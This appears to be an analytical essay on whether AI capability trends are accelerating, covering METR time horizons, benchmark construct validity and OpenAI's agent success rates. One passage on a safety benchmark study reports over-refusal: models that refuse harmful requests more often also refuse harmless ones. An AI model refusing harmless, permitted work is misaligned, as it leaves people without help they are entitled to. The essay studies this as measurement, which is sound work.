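The choice of tasks affects the measured acceleration almost as much as the choice of dates. The doubling time since 2019 is 1.8 times the doubling time since 2024 on the old task suite and 2.2 times on the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer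 and estimated the rest.

The apparent trend can also depend on the required success rate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, finds that the 80% horizon barely moved for a while after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. The 50% chart doesn't show as clear a slowdown.

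In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in its program, which had penalised steep success curves and so raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If it applied only at the end of the trend, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 92 days for a two-year trend and about 105 days for a six-month one. With the correction and newer models included, Poleg gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the long-term trend barely changed.

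Other reasonable choices have larger effects on the newest models. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has made public. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours two and a half months earlier. On the full suite, the horizon therefore doubled in about two months, which suggests a sharp acceleration. On the private tasks alone, doubling would have taken more than four months, which matches the average pace since 2023. This second estimate assumes that leaving out the public tasks wouldn't change Opus 4.5's figure much.

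METR traced almost all of this difference to a few open-ended machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate, so using the full suite is reasonable. But a conclusion about whether progress has sped up shouldn't depend on a handful of tasks. METR also tried assuming that success falls off equally steeply with task length for every model. This version best predicted results on left-out tasks, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

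### A plateau that didn't arrive

The choice of curve can even turn an accelerating trend into one that is about to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 t + \delta_2)$$

Here h is the horizon in minutes, γ is its ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how quickly and when it rises. The curve steepens until its inflection point, at half its ceiling, and then flattens. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If this were right, the horizon's monthly gain in hours would already have been shrinking for eight months when their paper came out.

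Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models dominate the result. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 minutes adds 100 to the total squared error. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, which managed 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The fit therefore gives little weight to the years in which the horizon grew from seconds to minutes, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

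Their curve has its inflection point between April 2025, when o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's old suite, and July, when Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes. The curve should be near 100 minutes at that point, which implies a ceiling of about twice that, or 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 289 minutes on the same suite. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, but the paper's data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November. That result alone didn't refute the curve, because its confidence interval started at 110 minutes. Later results make the ceiling much harder to defend. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and its interval starts just above that adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

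Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the results up to May couldn't distinguish the two forecasts. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against a plateau in the second half of 2026.

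The paper's stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own. Part of this point holds. METR avoids S-curves for a similar reason, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This makes it hard to rule out a plateau from the chart, and equally hard to predict when one will come.

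The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper at the top of a list of mistimed plateau forecasts, alongside repeated predictions that the growth of solar power was about to level off. It recommends assuming that a trend we don't understand will last about as long again as it already has. If we count from 2019, this rule gives AI progress another seven years, with a 22% chance of a change within two. But the rule depends on the starting date as much as METR's doubling times do. If the current trend began with the upturn of April 2024, it was two years old when the essay appeared in May 2026, and the chance of a slowdown or another acceleration within two more years would be about 50%.

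### Which releases count

Many trend charts include only models that set a new record. This keeps weak or outdated models from lowering the trend line, but the record also rises when companies release more models. Suppose several equally good models come out within six months, and each model's score has a random error of 2 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 1.1 points above the models' true level if there are two models and about 2.8 points above it if there are eight. Going from two releases to eight therefore raises the record by 1.7 points even if the models are no better. At the ECI's recent rate, that is about six weeks of progress.

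A lucky record can also hide later progress. The next few models may be better but fail to beat the inflated score, so they don't appear on the chart. The trend then looks like a jump followed by a stall.

More frequent releases also shorten the average delay, which steepens the chart for a while even without any noise. Suppose ability rises steadily by 15 points a year and we plot the best available score for each day. With a release every six months, the public score is on average 3.75 points behind what developers could release that day. With a release every two months, it is only 1.25 points behind. If companies switch from the first schedule to the second over a year, the gap shrinks by 2.5 points, so the chart rises by 17.5 points that year instead of 15.

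To test whether release schedules could explain the acceleration it found, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. It used record-setting models; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score on each day; and straight lines drawn from each record to the next. The straight lines prevent more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four, so the acceleration probably doesn't come from release schedules.

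Missing models are harder to correct for. METR warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and as of May 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the chart stays flat until METR measures a later model that sets one. Several months of steady progress then appear as a sudden jump.

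## How can one check that a metric measures the quantity of interest?

No single test can show that a metric measures the quantity of interest, but several checks can each expose a particular fault. An indicator can rank models correctly and still misstate how fast they are improving, so a check on acceleration has to compare changes over time as well as models at one date. The most detailed comparison with real work, made inside OpenAI, suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI agents complete reliably. Whether benchmarks also overstate how fast that length is growing depends on how reliable we require the agents to be.

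### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. We can check a typing test by watching people type, but we can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect check in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Researchers work out what else should be true if the test measures the trait, then look for it. For example, if a questionnaire measures anxiety, people's scores should rise just before an important exam. If they don't, something is wrong with the test or with the theory of anxiety, and researchers have to test further predictions to find out which.

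In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a rule. Two measures of the same trait should agree with each other more than with measures of other traits, even if the two use different methods. Suppose we test many AI models on mathematics and coding, using multiple-choice and open-ended questions for each. The table shows two sets of invented correlations.

| Tests compared | If the tests measure the two skills | If the format dominates |
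|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (multiple choice) and mathematics (open-ended) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics (multiple choice) and coding (multiple choice) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics (multiple choice) and coding (open-ended) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first set follows the rule. In the second, the scores mostly reflect how well a model copes with multiple-choice questions.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the rule to 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, ran 53 models on them and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed with each other no more than with benchmarks for other capabilities, such as knowledge. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, a shared format affected agreement more than a shared concept did.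 One widely reported test of social bias, the accuracy part of BBQ, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. A rising BBQ accuracy score could therefore show that models reason better, whether or not they have become less biased.

The capability results could mean that all these tests measure one general ability, which would support combining them into a single index, but they could also reflect the wide range of model sizes. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and very small models do badly at nearly everything, which raises every correlation and makes different skills hard to tell apart. Release dates have the same effect on trend charts, because newer models are better at most things. We would learn more about separate skills from models of similar size and age.

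Rankings also can't show whether the gaps between models are the right size. To check a claim of acceleration, we need a stricter version of Campbell and Fiske's rule, under which two measures of the same skill should speed up at about the same time and by a similar factor.

### Common faults in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these down to 522. Then 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

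Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half presented no evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but about half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers papers published up to 2024, and many of them are about benchmarks that never appear in a trend chart.

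Faults in a metric are most likely to distort a trend when they affect some generations of models more than others. For example, 21% of the benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which can be difficult in itself. Suppose four successive models can solve 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the problems, but produce the right format only 50%, 80%, 100% and 100% of the time. They score 20%, 40%, 60% and 70%. Problem-solving improved by ten points each time, but the scores rose by 20, 20 and 10 points, which looks like a slowdown.

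### Naming the quantity and inspecting the tasks

To check a metric, we first have to say what it should measure. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that every benchmark score already relies on a theory of capability, though evaluators rarely state it. Averaging scores, for example, assumes that all questions are equally informative. Item response theory, which the ECI uses, allows some questions to be more informative than others, so two models with the same average can get different ability estimates.

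Another theory, from educational testing, treats capability as a list of skills that a model either has or lacks. Suppose a task involves three skills, and models start with none and master one more each year. A model succeeds 95% of the time if it has the skills it needs, and 5% of the time, by luck, if it doesn't. If the task requires all three skills, the success rate stays at 5% for two years and jumps to 95% in the third. If any one skill is enough, the rate jumps to 95% in the first year and stays there. The same steady learning can therefore look like a sudden late jump or an early plateau, depending on how the task combines skills.

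"General capability" is too vague to check an indicator against. We could instead measure the share of research tasks, weighted by working time, that an agent completes without help, and see whether the indicator follows it.

The next step is to compare the tasks in the metric with the work we care about. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers. Lee points out that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear goals, while people in real workplaces may disagree about what needs doing or whether somebody did it well.

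This gap is hard to close. METR explains that developers can use any task that can be graded automatically to train a model with reinforcement learning. To write such tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to build more realistic training exercises than the AI companies have.

METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and argues that METR should have made this its headline result. This is a strong objection to reading the time horizon as a measure of ordinary work, but a weaker one to the trend, because METR's paper also found that models had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Even METR's messiest tasks leave out much of what makes a job messy, such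 as working with colleagues. We can find such gaps by inspecting a task set, but we need other data to learn how well AI does the missing work.

### Old and new models on the same questions

If an indicator bends upwards, we can retest old and new models on one fixed set of questions, with the same tools, budget and grading. If the bend disappears, it probably came from a change in the tests or the grading. If it remains, we can rule out that explanation.

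A frozen set covers only a limited range of ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had built a benchmark with questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later. METR had to combine three sets of tasks to put both on one chart. The questions in a frozen set are also more likely to leak as it ages. If they do, only the newer models can have learned the answers, so their progress will look too fast. Keeping the tools fixed causes another problem, because newer models may work best with tools that older models can't use.

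We can look for leaks and uneven training by checking whether old and new models with similar total scores do equally well on each question. Suppose half of a test's questions have been on the internet for years and the other half are secret. An old model and a new one both score 60% overall, but the old model gets 60% of each half right, while the new one gets 80% of the public questions and 40% of the secret ones. The new model has probably seen some of the answers, which the total score doesn't reveal. This check can't detect a distortion that affects every question equally, because it only compares questions with each other.

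This check also needs a lot of data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two random halves and picked the 25 questions that best separated the models in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Regularisation raised these figures to 68% and 76%. If random halves differ this much, a difference between old and new models could easily be chance. We should therefore compare it with the differences between random groups of the same size, which will be small because far fewer than 192 models have set records.

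### Refitting the trend and comparing measures

For a combined index, we can repeat the fit with other curves and with some benchmarks left out, then compare the slope ratios. If the ratio stays between 1.8 and 2.1, the claim of acceleration doesn't depend much on the method. If it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, as in METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic, we need a reason to prefer some of the methods.

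Data on individual questions can provide a reason to prefer one curve over another. On each of their eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reject the assumption that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. Curves that also allowed for guessing and careless mistakes hardly ever fitted better. But refitting can't expose an error that every version of an index contains. For example, if all the benchmarks consist of tidy tasks, refitting the index to a subset of them can't show whether that distorts the result.

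We therefore also need measures that wouldn't go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on a Russian technology site, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which is close to the 14 points on Epoch's public chart. The agreement makes a large calculation error unlikely, but it is little evidence that the index measures useful ability, since both versions use the same method. Comparing the ECI with revenue or completed work would be a much harder test.

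Independent measures sometimes show that we should not have combined the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. A single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities explained 77%. If a developer makes its model more cautious, the model's score for refusing harmful requests goes up and its score for answering harmless ones goes down, so the average could stay flat while the model's behaviour changes considerably.

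The most demanding check is to use the indicator to predict something outside the data used to build it. We have to fix the prediction in advance, including the expected delay, because choosing the delay afterwards can make almost any indicator seem to predict almost any result.

### Measuring light instead of lamps

William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), a history of lighting, shows how much a direct measure can reveal. People have bought candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity mostly for light, but conventional price indices follow the prices of these products. When a better product replaces an old one, statisticians often join the two price series without fully counting the extra light that customers get for their money. This resembles joining a new benchmark to an old one without correcting for how much ability each point represents.

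Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself, per lumen-hour. A lumen measures the amount of visible light a source gives off. He took some of the measurements for old technologies himself, for example by burning oil in a Roman-style lamp and recording its brightness with a light meter.

Between 1800 and 1992, the price of 1,000 lumen-hours fell from about 40 cents to about an eighth of a cent, without adjusting for inflation. A conventional price index for lighting would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period. Nordhaus concluded that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The error is just under 4% a year, small enough to go unnoticed in any single year.

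His data also show an acceleration. An ancient Babylonian had to work roughly 40 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, a worker in 1800 a little over five hours, and a worker in 1992 less than half a second. The working time needed halved about every 1,200 years before 1800 and about every 12 years afterwards, although part of the later fall came from higher wages.

The check worked because a lumen is the same whether it comes from a candle or a light bulb. Researchers have no equivalent unit for AI. Completed work is probably the closest, but one finished task can be much harder or more valuable than another, and people change which tasks they give to AI as it improves.

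### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In May 2025, when METR's time horizon had reached about an hour, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI hadn't automated more real work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them as part of their daily work.

OpenAI has since published data on how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. It published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second report with the same main title in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

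For the September report, an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would need. OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report updated the method, so these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases could greatly distort a success rate. If a quarter of the tasks had no clear outcome, a 46% success rate on the others would mean that agents completed between 35% and 60% of all tasks. The trend could also be wrong if the share of uncertain cases changed between March and October.

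The mix of tasks also changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the higher success rates. Success varies widely by kind of work, so a change in the mix could have a large effect on the overall rate. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 72% when answering technical questions, 35% when launching training runs, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, which range from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

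Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work: monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and the code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is plausible. According to OpenAI's September report, monitoring and technical help were among the kinds of agent use that had grown most since January, and agents now do well at both. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by publishing success rates for each kind of task over time, or by weighting the October results to match the mix of tasks in March.

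Even if the mix had stayed the same, a doubling from 23% to 46% would not show acceleration. We can calculate an average speed from two dates, but we need at least three dates to see whether the speed changed.

### Does a lower level mean a slower rate?

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses these data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. We would predict horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI from the models' ECI scores. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

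Part of this gap may come from different ways of timing people, since METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the project as well as those engineers did, the remaining gap is only a factor of about three. Naam mentions this difference in timing but argues that it is too small to explain the gap.

A gap in level alone doesn't show that the growth rates differ. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months in both the benchmark and real work, the real horizon is always about 20 months behind, and both rise equally fast on a logarithmic chart. The delay would matter for forecasting when AI will automate research, but it wouldn't mean that progress is slower than the benchmark indicates.

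Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. We can roughly check this against OpenAI's published success rates. Like METR, we assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. We also treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

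| Required success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same success rates imply fast growth if we measure the length of task that agents complete 35% of the time, but very slow growth if we measure the length they complete 80% of the time. The results differ because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

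We can also use this to test the ECI. At 16.4 points a year, OpenAI's version of the index would have gained 9.6 points between March and October. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, converted to the current scale, the 50% horizon doubles every 4.5 points, so it should have grown 4.4-fold. The success rates imply 2.6-fold growth. For the 80% horizon, Naam cites a rule of thumb of about five points per doubling, which predicts 3.8-fold growth, but the horizon grew only 1.3-fold. On this evidence, the ECI overstated the growth of real work at OpenAI, especially of work that people can hand over without checking closely.

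The 80% result is fragile because we have to extend the line from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, nearly double its March value. If one task in ten was faulty and impossible for any agent, the horizon for completing 80% of the possible ones would have grown from 15 to 26 minutes, doubling every nine months. That is still slower than the benchmark trend, so this correction weakens Naam's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. His estimate for 80% is probably better than this one because he had shorter tasks and monthly figures, but his comparison covers only four months, and the changing mix of tasks affects it too.

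Agents may be getting better at long research tasks nearly as fast as the benchmarks suggest, even if the work that people can safely leave to them is growing much more slowly. We can't tell from either result whether the pace has changed since last year, because OpenAI's figures cover only 2026.

### Trials and self-reports

A randomised trial avoids the problem that people choose which tasks to give to AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers listed tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were about 20% faster. If both figures refer to task time, the tasks done with AI took about one and a half times as long as the developers thought.

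By early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but METR had trouble measuring the effect. Some developers didn't want to work without AI, so they refused to take part or left out certain tasks. AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so a trial without them will underestimate the benefit, and the error will grow as developers come to depend on better tools. The trial could then miss a real acceleration, even though it is the most rigorous kind of study.

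Surveys are easier to repeat but much less reliable. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about twelve times as productive, and METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. The question is hard to answer because people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, including work they would never have started. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in a day, when each would have taken a day by hand. If only two are worth having, the useful output has at most doubled, even though the gain looks tenfold.

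OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, the first answer would imply that 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them. The agents would then make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below twelvefold. This estimate is rough because team members aren't interchangeable and the trade was hypothetical. The 1.7-fold and twelvefold figures also come from different companies, so some of the difference may be real.

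OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model, or with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This is strong evidence that researchers value the model, but the share choosing the latest model can't rise much next year, however fast the models improve. Answers to the headcount question can still rise, and asking it every few months could reveal a change of pace even if the answers are consistently too high or too low.
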